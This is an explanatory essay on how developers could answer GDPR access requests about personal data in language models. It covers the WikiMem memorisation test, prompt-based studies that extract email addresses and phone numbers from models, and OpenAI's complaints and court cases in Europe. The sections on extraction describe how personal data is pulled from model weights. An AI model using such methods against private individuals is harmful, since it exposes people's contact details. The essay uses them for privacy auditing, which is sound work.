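Under the French guidance, a developer should query its own model when somebody makes an access request, but the guidance doesn't prescribe a test. The closest to a purpose-built test is WikiMem, which Staufer designed for erasure requests and introduced in *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025). Researchers already had methods for making a model forget particular facts, but these needed a list of the facts to remove, and there was no good way to draw up that list for one person. A developer needs the same list to answer an access request.

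### How WikiMem scores a fact

WikiMem takes its facts from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. Wikidata stores a fact as a person, a property and a value, such as "Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth, Paris". Staufer kept the 243 properties that Wikidata records for at least 100 people. They include occupation, spouse, blood type and criminal convictions. WikiMem has 5,650 sentence templates for these properties, with gaps for the name and the value.

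The test of one fact goes like this.

1. The tester puts the person's name and the true value into eleven sentences that all state the same fact, one plain and ten paraphrased.
2. The tester makes 100 false versions of each sentence, using values that belong to other people.
3. For every version, the tester calculates how probable the model makes that text.
4. The tester corrects these figures for values that would be probable after any similar name.
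5. The tester ranks the 101 values. If the true one comes first, the model passes for that wording.

The measure in the third step is the negative log-likelihood. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as with the four tokens of Lena's phone number. Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers take the logarithm of each probability and add them up, which gives the log-likelihood. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so they also reverse the sign:

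NLL = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

A text that the model is certain to produce scores 0, and less probable texts score higher. Lena's phone number, with four probabilities of 0.9, scores about 0.4.

Suppose that Lena's birthday is 14 March 1991 and that the date splits into three tokens. After "Lena Hartog's date of birth is", the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.05. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 2.3 + 0.9 + 3.0 = 6.2, or a probability of 0.002 for the whole date. That figure means little by itself because some dates are more common in text than others. The tester therefore repeats the calculation with scrambled versions of her name, such as "Lnea Hartgo", and takes the difference in NLL.

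| Date | NLL after her name | Average NLL after scrambled names | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 March 1991 (true) | 6.2 | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| 2 May 1985 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 0.2 |
| 1 January 1990 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 |

Of these three dates, a chatbot would be most likely to answer 1 January 1990, which is wrong. But that date is just as probable after the scrambled names, so it scores nothing. The true date is about 20 times more probable after Lena's real name than after the scrambled names, so it ranks first. The test has detected a trace of her birthday that an ordinary question would probably not have revealed.

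Staufer's published formula also compares the name with a generic subject, "this person". At the setting used in the study, that term cancels out, leaving the subtraction in the table. Staufer also measures how far the true value scores above the highest-scoring false one, here 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8, relative to the usual gap between candidates.

### Fame, model size and how to count

Staufer tested 15 models, with between 410 million and 70 billion weights, on 200 people. Half of the people had a high web presence and half a low one, judged by the length, readership and number of translations of their Wikipedia articles. Even those with a low web presence were far better documented than someone like the secretary of a rowing club. The test covered only five of the 243 properties: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship, so it included no birth dates or phone numbers.

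All the models had higher memorisation rates for well-known people than for lesser-known people. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, had a rate of 38.8 percent for the well-known group and 22.4 percent for the lesser-known group. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 29.0 and 13.5 percent.

The link with size is weaker. Among the Pythia models, which researchers built to study training, the rate for lesser-known people rose from 4.4 percent at 410 million weights to 11.7 percent at 6.9 billion, then fell to 9.5 percent at 12 billion. The 70-billion version of Llama 3.1 also scored lower than the 8-billion one for this group. However, the lead of the true value over the false ones kept growing with size. Staufer suggests that larger models encode facts with more certainty but don't necessarily memorise more of them.

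Mistral Small 24B, a fairly large model, had memorised nothing about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. Staufer checked a few of the failures by hand, gave the model hints from Wikipedia, and got only generalities. The developer may have filtered the training data or removed duplicates. If so, a developer's decisions about data can matter more than model size, and Lena couldn't infer much from size alone.

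These rates come from a strict count, which requires the model to rank the true value first consistently across the different wordings. If one successful wording is enough, the rate for well-known people in Llama 3.1 8B rises from 38.8 percent to more than 80 percent. Staufer thinks this lenient count may be closer to the law, because the legal test for an anonymous model concerns whether somebody could reasonably extract the data. But the lenient count also includes more correct answers produced by chance. A model that had retained nothing would rank the true value first about once in 101 tries. If the results for eleven wordings were independent, it would succeed at least once for about 10 percent of facts. Results for real paraphrases are related, so the true figure is probably lower, though it would be higher for facts that can be guessed from a name.

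### Getting the data out

WikiMem shows which value a model favours. Extraction experiments are a stricter test, because the model has to output the data. According to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), researchers showed in 2021 that they could extract names, phone numbers and email addresses from OpenAI's GPT-2 using only prompts. A year later, others showed that a filter blocking every exact copy of the training text still let information through if the prompt asked for a slightly different style.

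*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that most of the personal details people obtained from early models were random or fake. A model that continues "please send an email to" nearly always writes something that looks like an address, whether or not the address exists. Researchers therefore have to check outputs against the training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes prompting GPT-J-6B 5,000 times with only a blank email header. The outputs contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails, a collection of company correspondence in the model's training data.

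Three recent studies tested models by giving them the words that came before personal data in training text. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) used the Pile, a public training set of 383 billion tokens. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) used web pages from the Pile and included newer models. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covered 32 languages. The table shows one model from each study.

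| Study | Model | Text given | Email addresses output | Phone numbers output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subramani and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | Up to 80 tokens | About 20% | 3–5% |
| Nazare and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 200 tokens | 7% | 13% |
| Luo and colleagues | mGPT 13B | 100 tokens | 1.1% | 0.2% |

The differences are large, and the studies used different models, pages and prompts, so Lena could not apply a single rate to her own number. Subramani and colleagues had only 483 items, because they checked by hand that each one was genuine. Nazare and colleagues had thousands, but Meta has not confirmed that it trained Llama on the pages they used. In their tests, Llama 3.2 3B output a larger share of the phone numbers than of the email addresses, although they describe phone numbers as the kind of data that leaks least.

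Luo and colleagues argue that most apparent leaks come from clues in the prompt rather than memorisation. If the text before an email address mentions Anna Jansen and her employer, a model can combine anna.jansen@ with the company's domain without having seen the address. The phone numbers their models got right mostly followed text that already contained most of the digits, such as a fax number. When they counted only items with little overlap between prompt and answer, recovery fell to nearly zero in all 32 languages. The eight methods they tested for detecting whether a passage was in the training data did little better than chance.

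This is a serious objection to the higher figures, because the other two teams also supplied text from the original page, but it is not a conclusive one. An address that can be worked out from somebody's name may still be in the weights, and Luo and colleagues' method excludes such cases. Their models also repeated very little even before they applied the restriction, so those models may memorise less than others.

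Nazare and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this. They translated the English prompts into four other languages and confirmed on a sample that the translations were not already online. A fax number stays the same in translation, so if the model had produced most of the phone numbers by copying its digits, the translated prompts should have recovered almost as many. With Llama 3.2 3B, they recovered less than 30 percent as many. The objection is stronger for social media handles, because a page often contains the user's name in a similar form and the translated prompts recovered up to 91 percent as many handles.

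Lena's mobile number suits this kind of test fairly well. The digits can't be inferred from her name, and the model would have nowhere to copy them from unless they also appear elsewhere on the club's page.

### Commercial models and ordinary people

These experiments used models whose weights anyone can download. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) adapted WikiMem to commercial models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. Commercial chat services report probabilities only for text the model writes, if they report any, so outsiders can't get the probability of a sentence they wrote themselves. The researchers instead had the model complete fragments such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho". They ended each fragment with either the first two characters of the true answer or one of 20 random pairs, and checked which answers recurred.

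One study compared 100 famous people with 100 invented names. Most models gave more consistent answers for the famous people, as expected if the method works. But they also gave some consistent answers for the invented names. When asked for a phone number, many models repeatedly answered "+1", the country code for the United States and Canada.

Next, 303 EU residents tested their own names on GPT-4o. For 11 of 50 kinds of fact, participants judged at least 60 percent of the answers correct. The 11 included sex or gender (94 percent), native language, eye colour and hair colour. GPT-4o gave the right date of birth for 2 of 44 people and the right phone number for none of the 4 who tried. Answers were right about twice as often for facts that participants had seen or put online, which suggests that memorisation played some part.

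Staufer and Morehouse doubt that guessing explains the results for eye colour, because accuracy was also high for people with blue eyes, although brown is more common. But a model given the fragment "eye colour is bl" will probably write "blue" whoever the person is. The random letter pairs always contained a vowel, so none could be "bl" or "br". The researchers subtracted what the model would say about an unspecified person, which should remove some of this effect. I would still not read the 11 kinds of fact as a count of what GPT-4o has memorised.

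The phone number result is very weak evidence, because fewer than 3 percent of participants tested their number. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, people were more worried about a model producing their phone number than about any other kind of fact, but participants may have avoided testing it because they would have had to type it in.

### What a correct answer proves

Such tests can't fully answer an access request, because they can only check facts that somebody already has. Lena asks what the developer holds about her. If she sends her number, birthday and address, the developer can test those three, but it won't discover that the model also links her name to an old court case unless somebody thinks to test for that. She also has to give the developer personal data to find out whether it already had that data.

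A model may also give a correct answer by guessing. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, write that such tests establish "associations, not provenance". The output alone doesn't show whether the model memorised a record, inferred the fact from the name, combined several clues or gave the most common answer. This matters less when the fact is hard to guess. The chance of guessing a full date of birth is less than 1 in 35,000, whereas a guess that someone called Lena is a woman will nearly always be right.

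Staufer and Morehouse propose that the right of access should cover data that people supplied or that a company obtained elsewhere, but not facts a model inferred. A developer could hardly apply that rule if it can't tell whether a model memorised a fact or inferred it. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the *CRIF* ruling, in which the Court of Justice treated a credit agency's own assessments as personal data.

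Namesakes cause a different kind of error. If another Lena Hartog were a well-known speed skater, the model might give the skater's birthday, and the developer could send one woman's data to the other. Adding "secretary of a rowing club in Utrecht" to the prompt would help identify the right person, but Staufer and colleagues warn that such context can steer a model towards stereotypes. When Staufer added true facts about the person to the WikiMem sentences, memorisation rates fell in every model.

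A wrong answer or a refusal is no more conclusive. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI removed personal data from the training set "where feasible" and trained the model to reject requests for private information. A refusal may therefore show only that this training worked. An output filter can also hide memorised data from anyone testing from outside. The developer can switch off its filter and test the model directly, so it should tell Lena whether it did.

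### False hits and missed facts

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly wrong hits if the model has memorised few of the facts being tested. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests 1,000 facts from access requests, and its model has memorised 50 of them. If the test detects 80 percent of the memorised facts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it produces 40 correct hits and about 48 wrong ones.

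| | Memorised | Not memorised | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test finds the fact | 40 | 48 | 88 |
| Test finds nothing | 10 | 902 | 912 |

More than half of the 88 hits are false, so a developer that told all 88 people its model had memorised their data would be wrong more often than right. Only 10 of the 912 negative results are wrong, but that is mainly because so few facts were memorised. A developer that ran no test and told everyone their data had not been memorised would be right 95 percent of the time.

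The same test would work much better for a celebrity. If the model had memorised 500 of the 1,000 facts, the developer would get 400 true hits and 25 false ones. A test that researchers have validated on famous people may therefore be unreliable for private individuals, who are the most likely to be surprised by the answer.

A developer can reduce false alarms by repeating the test with different false values, though a namesake would probably cause the same mistake again. It can also require the model to output the data exactly. This almost eliminates lucky guesses for a phone number, but it misses weaker traces like the birthday in the first example.

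Missed facts are harder to deal with. Suppose a certain prompt makes the model output Lena's number 1 percent of the time. There is an 82 percent chance that the number won't appear in 20 attempts, and a 37 percent chance that it won't appear in 100. The developer can instead calculate the probability of her number after that prompt directly. But it can't do this for every prompt that somebody might write, so no finite set of prompts can prove that the model has retained nothing. The wording of the prompt also matters a great deal. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the original English text, they recovered only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and handles.

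### Searching the training data instead

The law firm VISCHER lists four ways to answer an access request about a model. The developer can ask the model standard questions about the person, search its logs of past conversations, run prompts the person has written, or say which of the person's data was in the training set. VISCHER considers the logs closest to the purpose of the right of access, because they show data the developer has actually processed. It warns that people who learn their data was in the training set may wrongly conclude that the model also contains it.

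Searching training data on this scale is feasible. Subramani and colleagues ran pattern searches over the entire Pile and found about 1.28 million strings that looked like North American phone numbers. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that only about 278,000 were genuine. One of the false hits was 2147483647, a number programmers often use, which starts with the Dallas area code. A search for Lena's phone number would return far fewer false hits because it would match only that number.

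*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reports that language models can fail to recognise ambiguous names as names, so a developer that used such a model to find every passage about a person would miss some. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) describes finding many other personal details, such as birthdays, email addresses and home addresses, in C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text that many developers have used for training.

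Searching the training data is a poor substitute for testing the weights, because most of what a search finds won't be recoverable from the model. Pythia 6.9B repeated only 3 to 5 percent of the phone numbers in its training data, even when prompted with the exact text that preceded them. A search that finds nothing also doesn't prove that the model can't produce Lena's data. The developer may have searched for the wrong spelling, or built its product on a model that another company trained on different data. The model may also combine details from several passages, none of which names Lena in full.

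| Method | What the developer needs | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search the training data | A stored copy and the person's details | Other spellings, passages without the name, and whether the weights retained anything |
| Give the model the text before the data | The original passage | Data that appears only after other prompts |
| Rank the true fact against false ones | The fact and the model's probabilities | Facts that nobody thought to test |
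| Ask the chatbot ordinary questions | The person's name | Data behind a filter or refusal, or that needs a particular wording |
| Search conversation logs | Logs that have not expired | Anything that no user has asked about |

The search is most useful as preparation for a test of the weights, as in the French procedure. The exact words before Lena's number in the passage work much better as a prompt than a question she makes up. The passage may also contain details she didn't mention, so the developer no longer depends on her to supply every fact.

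The result would be the probability that the model produces Lena's number after the club's text. A probability of 0.66 would clearly indicate memorisation, and one in a hundred million would be no better than chance, but one in a thousand is harder to classify. It is 100,000 times higher than chance, so the weights have probably retained something about her number, but a user who entered the same prompt would almost never see it. None of these studies establishes whether the developer should answer yes or no in that case, so the most informative reply would give Lena the probability and the prompt used to measure it.

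## Access requests made to OpenAI

People began asking OpenAI for their personal data within months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and some complained to data protection authorities about the answers. Documents from complaints in the Netherlands, Poland and Austria show some of what OpenAI sent and left out. The Dutch complaint is the most informative because the person asked specifically for training data and the case has ended.

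### A Dutch request for training data

The person wrote to OpenAI on 17 June 2023 and was dissatisfied with the reply, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). The Irish authority signed the record on 9 May 2025, and it became public in 2026. The record gives neither the date nor the content of the first reply, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI met the one-month deadline.

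The person complained to the Dutch authority on 4 October 2023. The Dutch authority passed the complaint to Ireland on 2 April 2024, about seven weeks after the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. The Irish authority first wrote to OpenAI about the complaint on 25 September 2024, more than 15 months after the request. OpenAI sent the person a fuller answer on 16 October.

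| What the person had asked for | What the October letter contained, according to the Irish authority |
| --- | --- |
| The categories of personal data OpenAI processed about them | The categories |
| A copy of all personal data used to train any model, and the legal ground for using it | A copy of "the personal data held" and further information about training |
| The names of third parties that received their data | Who received it, though perhaps only by category |
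| The names of third parties that supplied their data | A statement that OpenAI uses information publicly available on the internet |
| Whether OpenAI thought any of its processing fell under the GDPR's article on automated decisions | Nothing recorded |

The letter also explained how long OpenAI keeps data. The Irish authority's record only summarises the letter, so OpenAI may have covered the legal ground and automated decisions even though the record doesn't mention them.

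The next day, the person replied that they were still dissatisfied because OpenAI's system did not make their data easily accessible. They also objected to OpenAI training on their data, including anything about them that search engines could find.

OpenAI answered on 4 November. It wrote that its training data is unstructured and not linked to particular identities, and that it has no search-engine-style index for finding data about an individual. It said it could check the data for a verified identifier such as an email address, but that this would not find everything related to the person. It had checked for the person's verified email address and found no instances. In response to the objection, it promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

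OpenAI was more candid in this letter than many of the replies in the EDPB's 2024 check were, because it explained why its search was incomplete. The letter also confirms that OpenAI can search its training data for specific text. The record mentions no search for the person's name or phone number, or for web pages about them.

A search for a person's email address can miss pages that identify them in other ways. Suppose Lena sent OpenAI the same request. She signed up with her email address, but the rowing club's page gives only her name and mobile number. A search for the email address would find nothing, so she would get the same answer as the Dutch complainant even if the page were in the training data. She would do better to ask OpenAI to search for her mobile number, though OpenAI might first want proof that the number is hers.

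OpenAI's promise about future training has a similar weakness. If "verified personal data" meant the email address, OpenAI had promised to remove something from future training data that it hadn't found in the existing data. Filtering by name would catch more, but it would also remove text about everyone else with that name. Neither filter would change the models OpenAI had already trained.

### How the Irish authority closed the case

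The Irish authority concluded that OpenAI had now provided the requested data and that the dispute appeared to be over. It asked the person to reply by a set date if they disagreed. They did not, and on 1 April 2025 the authority told its Dutch counterpart that it considered the complaint resolved and withdrawn.

OpenAI does not appear to have provided everything. The person asked for all the personal data it had used in training, and OpenAI wrote that its check could not find all of it. The authority may have meant that OpenAI had provided whatever it could reasonably find. That might be the right legal standard for training data, but the record contains no argument for it and no legal finding.

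The person's silence is weak evidence that they were satisfied. They had rejected the October letter within a day, so their silence after the November one may mean they found it more convincing. They may also have given up, well over a year after making the request. They had the right to ask the Irish High Court to review how the authority had handled the complaint, but few people would go to court in another country over an access request.

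Ireland's Data Protection Commission handled an ordinary complaint about Google in almost the same way. Its other *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), dated 15 August, concerns someone who asked Google for their data when it was shutting down its podcast service. They were unhappy with what they got and complained in Hamburg in June 2024. Google explained how to get the data with its self-service export tool. The Irish authority passed this on, heard nothing more from the complainant and closed the case.

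Both records contain the same passage, in which the authority says that such complaints suit amicable resolution when "there is an obvious solution to the dispute". That is reasonable for podcasts, because the user can open the export and check whether their subscriptions are there. The OpenAI complaint had no such solution, because the company did not know what its training data contained about the person.

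The record of the Dutch case also mentions no test of the model weights. The person had asked only for data used in training and had not expressly asked for such a test. The authority could have raised the matter itself. It had asked the EDPB about personal data in trained models in September 2024, the same month that it first wrote to OpenAI about this complaint. The EDPB adopted its opinion in December, more than three months before the authority treated the complaint as resolved, but the record doesn't mention the opinion.

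### Olejnik's complaint in Poland

Łukasz Olejnik, an independent security and privacy researcher, made a similar request nearly three months before the Dutch complainant. He had asked ChatGPT for his biography, which gave the wrong title and date for one of his articles and credited him with several he hadn't written. On 27 March 2023 he asked OpenAI to correct the biography and to send him all the information it had about him, both as a user and from "the external data that you used".

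In *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, Olejnik's lawyer, Gawronski (2023), quotes from the emails that followed. The complaint gives only Olejnik's side, but the quotations show fairly clearly what OpenAI was willing to send.

OpenAI replied on 18 April, within the month, and attached a document headed as a response to an access request. The document listed purposes, categories of data, recipients and storage periods. It also explained how Olejnik could get copies of his account details, billing information, IP address, chat history, uploads, messages to customer support and forum posts. Training data was not on the list. OpenAI answered his question about sources in one sentence, saying that it obtained data sets from publicly available sources, such as the internet, and from third parties it had checked.

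Olejnik asked for more detail the next day. In May OpenAI sent links to a list of the companies that process data on its behalf, although he had asked who received his data. Its last message, on 7 June, explained in general terms how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 work, where their data comes from and which companies are affiliated with OpenAI. OpenAI had answered every email, but after more than two months it had not given Olejnik any passage from the training data or said that it had looked for one.

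He had also asked about the logic of any automated processing. OpenAI first sent a garbled sentence that seemed to say it did make automated decisions with legal or similar effects, and later corrected it. OpenAI argued that the rules on such decisions didn't apply because a human always types the prompt. The conclusion was probably right, but the same reasoning would exempt almost any system that takes typed queries, even though the person who types a question isn't reviewing the answer before it affects the person it describes.

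Some of Olejnik's arguments are also weak. He had asked ChatGPT how it worked out that he was male, and it replied that it had analysed photos and biographical sources. Gawronski cites this reply as a description of how OpenAI processed Olejnik's data. But a model's account of its own workings is only more generated text, and ChatGPT could have guessed he was male from the name Łukasz alone.

A better argument, made by Gawronski, is that OpenAI should have listed its users as a category of recipient, because anyone who asks ChatGPT about Olejnik may receive his personal data. OpenAI couldn't be expected to name every user, but telling Lena that strangers can get her number by asking for it would be more useful to her than a list of hosting companies.

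OpenAI told Olejnik it could not correct the biography but could stop ChatGPT from generating his name. According to the complaint, OpenAI had at first applied such a block, which he had not asked for, and treated his request as fulfilled. This kind of block filters ChatGPT's output and affects everyone who shares the name.

Olejnik complained to the Polish authority on 29 August 2023. He wanted it to order OpenAI to answer his request properly and to hand over its data protection impact assessment, an internal analysis of the risks to people. On his blog, Olejnik gives timing as one reason he did not complain in Ireland. He also relied on a French decision about Google, which held that an Irish office with no power over how the company uses data does not make Ireland the lead authority.

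The Polish authority opened a case within weeks. Its president told Reuters that the case involved many provisions of data protection law and that the authority would put questions to OpenAI (*Poland investigates OpenAI over privacy concerns*, 2023). In May 2025 the authority's president expected a decision within weeks (Newman, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*, 2025). But iubenda, which sells privacy software, found no final public decision as of August 2026, more than three years after Olejnik's request, according to its guide *OpenAI GDPR Compliance*.

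### The Austrian complaint and the move to Ireland

In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT processed inaccurate data about a person and that the person couldn't access the data it processed. The group's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records how the complaint then moved between authorities.

The Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement in May and warned that it would otherwise send the case to Ireland. On 22 June OpenAI sent the person another reply to the access request. According to noyb, the reply "still seems to be not complete", though the log contains no details of what was missing. On 22 July the Austrian authority gave notice of a settlement and allowed two weeks to challenge it. It also refused to let noyb see a letter from OpenAI, but in August it confirmed that the letter was not confidential and that it had already sent noyb a full copy.

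The group filed its objections on 5 August, the last day for doing so. In September the Austrian authority decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and in January 2025 the Irish authority passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units. That is the last entry in the log, and noyb still listed the case as pending in December 2025.

In both the Dutch and the Austrian cases, OpenAI wrote to the person again within about a month of an authority contacting it, so a complaint seems to be a fairly reliable way to get another letter. Whether the case then continued depended heavily on the complainant. The Dutch person did not answer the authority's message, and the case ended. In the Austrian case, noyb filed a legal submission within a two-week deadline that somebody without a lawyer might easily have missed, and the case continued without a ruling.

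In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of murdering two of his children and trying to murder a third. He too had received a standard reply from OpenAI, a "template-answer" according to the complaint (noyb, 2025). The case is about accuracy rather than access, and noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. By June 2025 this complaint had also gone to Ireland, according to noyb's log.

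### The Italian fine and the Rome court

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took much stronger action against OpenAI than the other national authorities did, though not in response to an access request. It opened an investigation after a bug on 20 March 2023 showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. On 30 March it temporarily restricted OpenAI's use of data about people in Italy. On 11 April it agreed to lift the restriction if OpenAI met nine conditions.

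Several of these conditions, listed in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), gave rights to people who had never used ChatGPT but might appear in its training data. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining that it collected their data for training, and provide an online tool for objecting. It also had to let them have inaccurate data corrected or, if correction was technically impossible, erased. The Garante set a deadline of 30 April for these measures.

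By 28 April, OpenAI had reported that people in Europe could object or request erasure through an online form or by email. It was still researching how to correct a model. In November 2023, it told the Garante that it corrected errors where it could, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), and that where this was not enough, it kept the person's information out of the outputs. It added that its models refused requests for private information, except when the requests concerned public figures.

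This was progress for people like Lena, who could have used the form, without opening an account, to object to OpenAI training on the rowing club's page. But none of the nine conditions dealt with access requests. The Garante required OpenAI to let people object to the use of their data and have errors corrected, though it gave them no new way to find out what data OpenAI had used. Somebody who wants an error corrected has to discover it first, as Olejnik did by asking ChatGPT about himself.

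The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and published on 20 December. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) reports that the fine was 1.58 percent of the company's worldwide turnover for 2023. The authority found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the data breach and could not show that it had identified a legal basis before it began training. OpenAI also had no system for checking users' ages and had not carried out a public information campaign in the form the Garante required.

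The most important finding for individual rights is that, on 30 March 2023, OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English and gave no information about training on the data of people who did not use ChatGPT. Those people had little reason to send an access request to a company they had no dealings with. The Garante therefore ordered another campaign, to run for six months on radio and television, in newspapers and online, explaining how OpenAI collects data for training and how people can object or have their data corrected or erased.

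The Garante did not rule on whether ChatGPT's errors about people broke the GDPR's accuracy rule. It regarded this as a continuing problem, so it sent that part of the case to the Irish Data Protection Commission, which had become OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024. It kept the parts it considered finished before that date.

OpenAI challenged the decision, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled it because the Garante had lost the power to decide. Under a 2019 EDPB opinion, if a company acquires a main establishment in an EU country while a case is still open, the case passes to that country's authority. An authority's power becomes fixed only when it adopts a final decision, and the Garante had not done so by February 2024. The judge saw no legal basis for treating finished infringements differently, which would require an authority to examine what a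 company had done before knowing whether it had power over the case.

The court didn't examine OpenAI's nine other objections, which included challenges to the findings on transparency and on the legal basis for training. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI respected people's rights at the time, but it removes a decision that those people could have cited. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Europe's response to ChatGPT had produced "a single enforcement decision".

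The court published its full reasons on 28 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. A week later two legal scholars, Christakis and Monga (2026), argued in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the ruling might leave no authority able to act on OpenAI's conduct around the launch. The Garante no longer can, and they doubt that the Irish authority can punish something that ended before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no establishment in the EU. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat all of these cases by opening an office in one EU country shortly before a fine.

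The gap they describe is probably smaller for access requests. An unanswered request remains open after a company opens an office, because the person still doesn't have their data. The Irish authority took on the Dutch complaint, although the person had made the request eight months before it became the lead authority. It settled the case, so nobody tested whether it could have issued a reprimand or a fine. A late but complete reply in 2023 would be harder to pursue, because the infringement ended when the reply arrived.

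The Italian court's ruling could also affect Olejnik's complaint. If the Polish authority followed the same reasoning, it would have to send the complaint to Ireland, where most cross-border complaints end in settlement. But the ruling doesn't bind the Polish authority, and in May 2025 the authority's president evidently still thought it could decide the case itself.

### OpenAI's figures and other developers

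People can request their data from OpenAI through ChatGPT, an online privacy portal or email. According to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), the company received 1,633,986 access requests worldwide in 2024, denied 534 of them (about one in 3,000) and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. Spotify answered fewer than half as many requests in its first 13 months under the GDPR.

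Those figures mostly measure how well OpenAI exports account data. OpenAI could hardly answer 1.6 million requests that quickly unless software handled nearly all of them. It also counts requests that it completed "in whole or in part", so a reply that contained someone's chat history and nothing about training would count as completed. OpenAI reports completing 739,248 deletion requests as well, but deleting an account removes nothing from the weights of a model it has already trained.

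Lena could therefore expect her account data within days. She would need to write a separate letter about the rowing club's page. Judging by the Dutch and Polish cases, the first answer might contain only general information about training. She should give the club's web address and her number at the start, and ask which searches and tests OpenAI ran.

Nearly all of this evidence is about OpenAI, and the Google complaint was about an ordinary podcast service. The evidence therefore can't show how Google, Meta, Anthropic, Mistral or xAI handle access requests about training data or models.

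The Irish Data Protection Commission has also taken the social network X to court over its use of personal data to train the chatbot Grok. Irish law allows the Commission to ask the High Court to suspend or prohibit processing when people's rights need urgent protection. The proceedings ended in September 2024 after X agreed to permanently restrict its use of EU users' data for training, according to PYMNTS's *Ireland Ends Legal Battle with X Over AI Data Use* (2024). The case concerned whether X could use the data and did not address how it would have to answer users' access requests.

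Some kinds of training data are easier to link to a person than others. A post on X belongs to an account, so the company can find everything a user has written there without building an index of people. If it trains a model on those posts, it can't easily argue that it has no way to tell whose they are, unless it deletes the originals.

In May 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that it trained on public web pages, licensed material, and text from its users and the trainers it hires. It stores chat histories by account and promised the Dutch complainant that it would not train on content from their account, so it must be able to identify that content. It could presumably have told them which of their earlier chats had been eligible for training, even if it kept no list of the ones it used. The Irish record doesn't show that OpenAI offered this information or that the authority asked for it.
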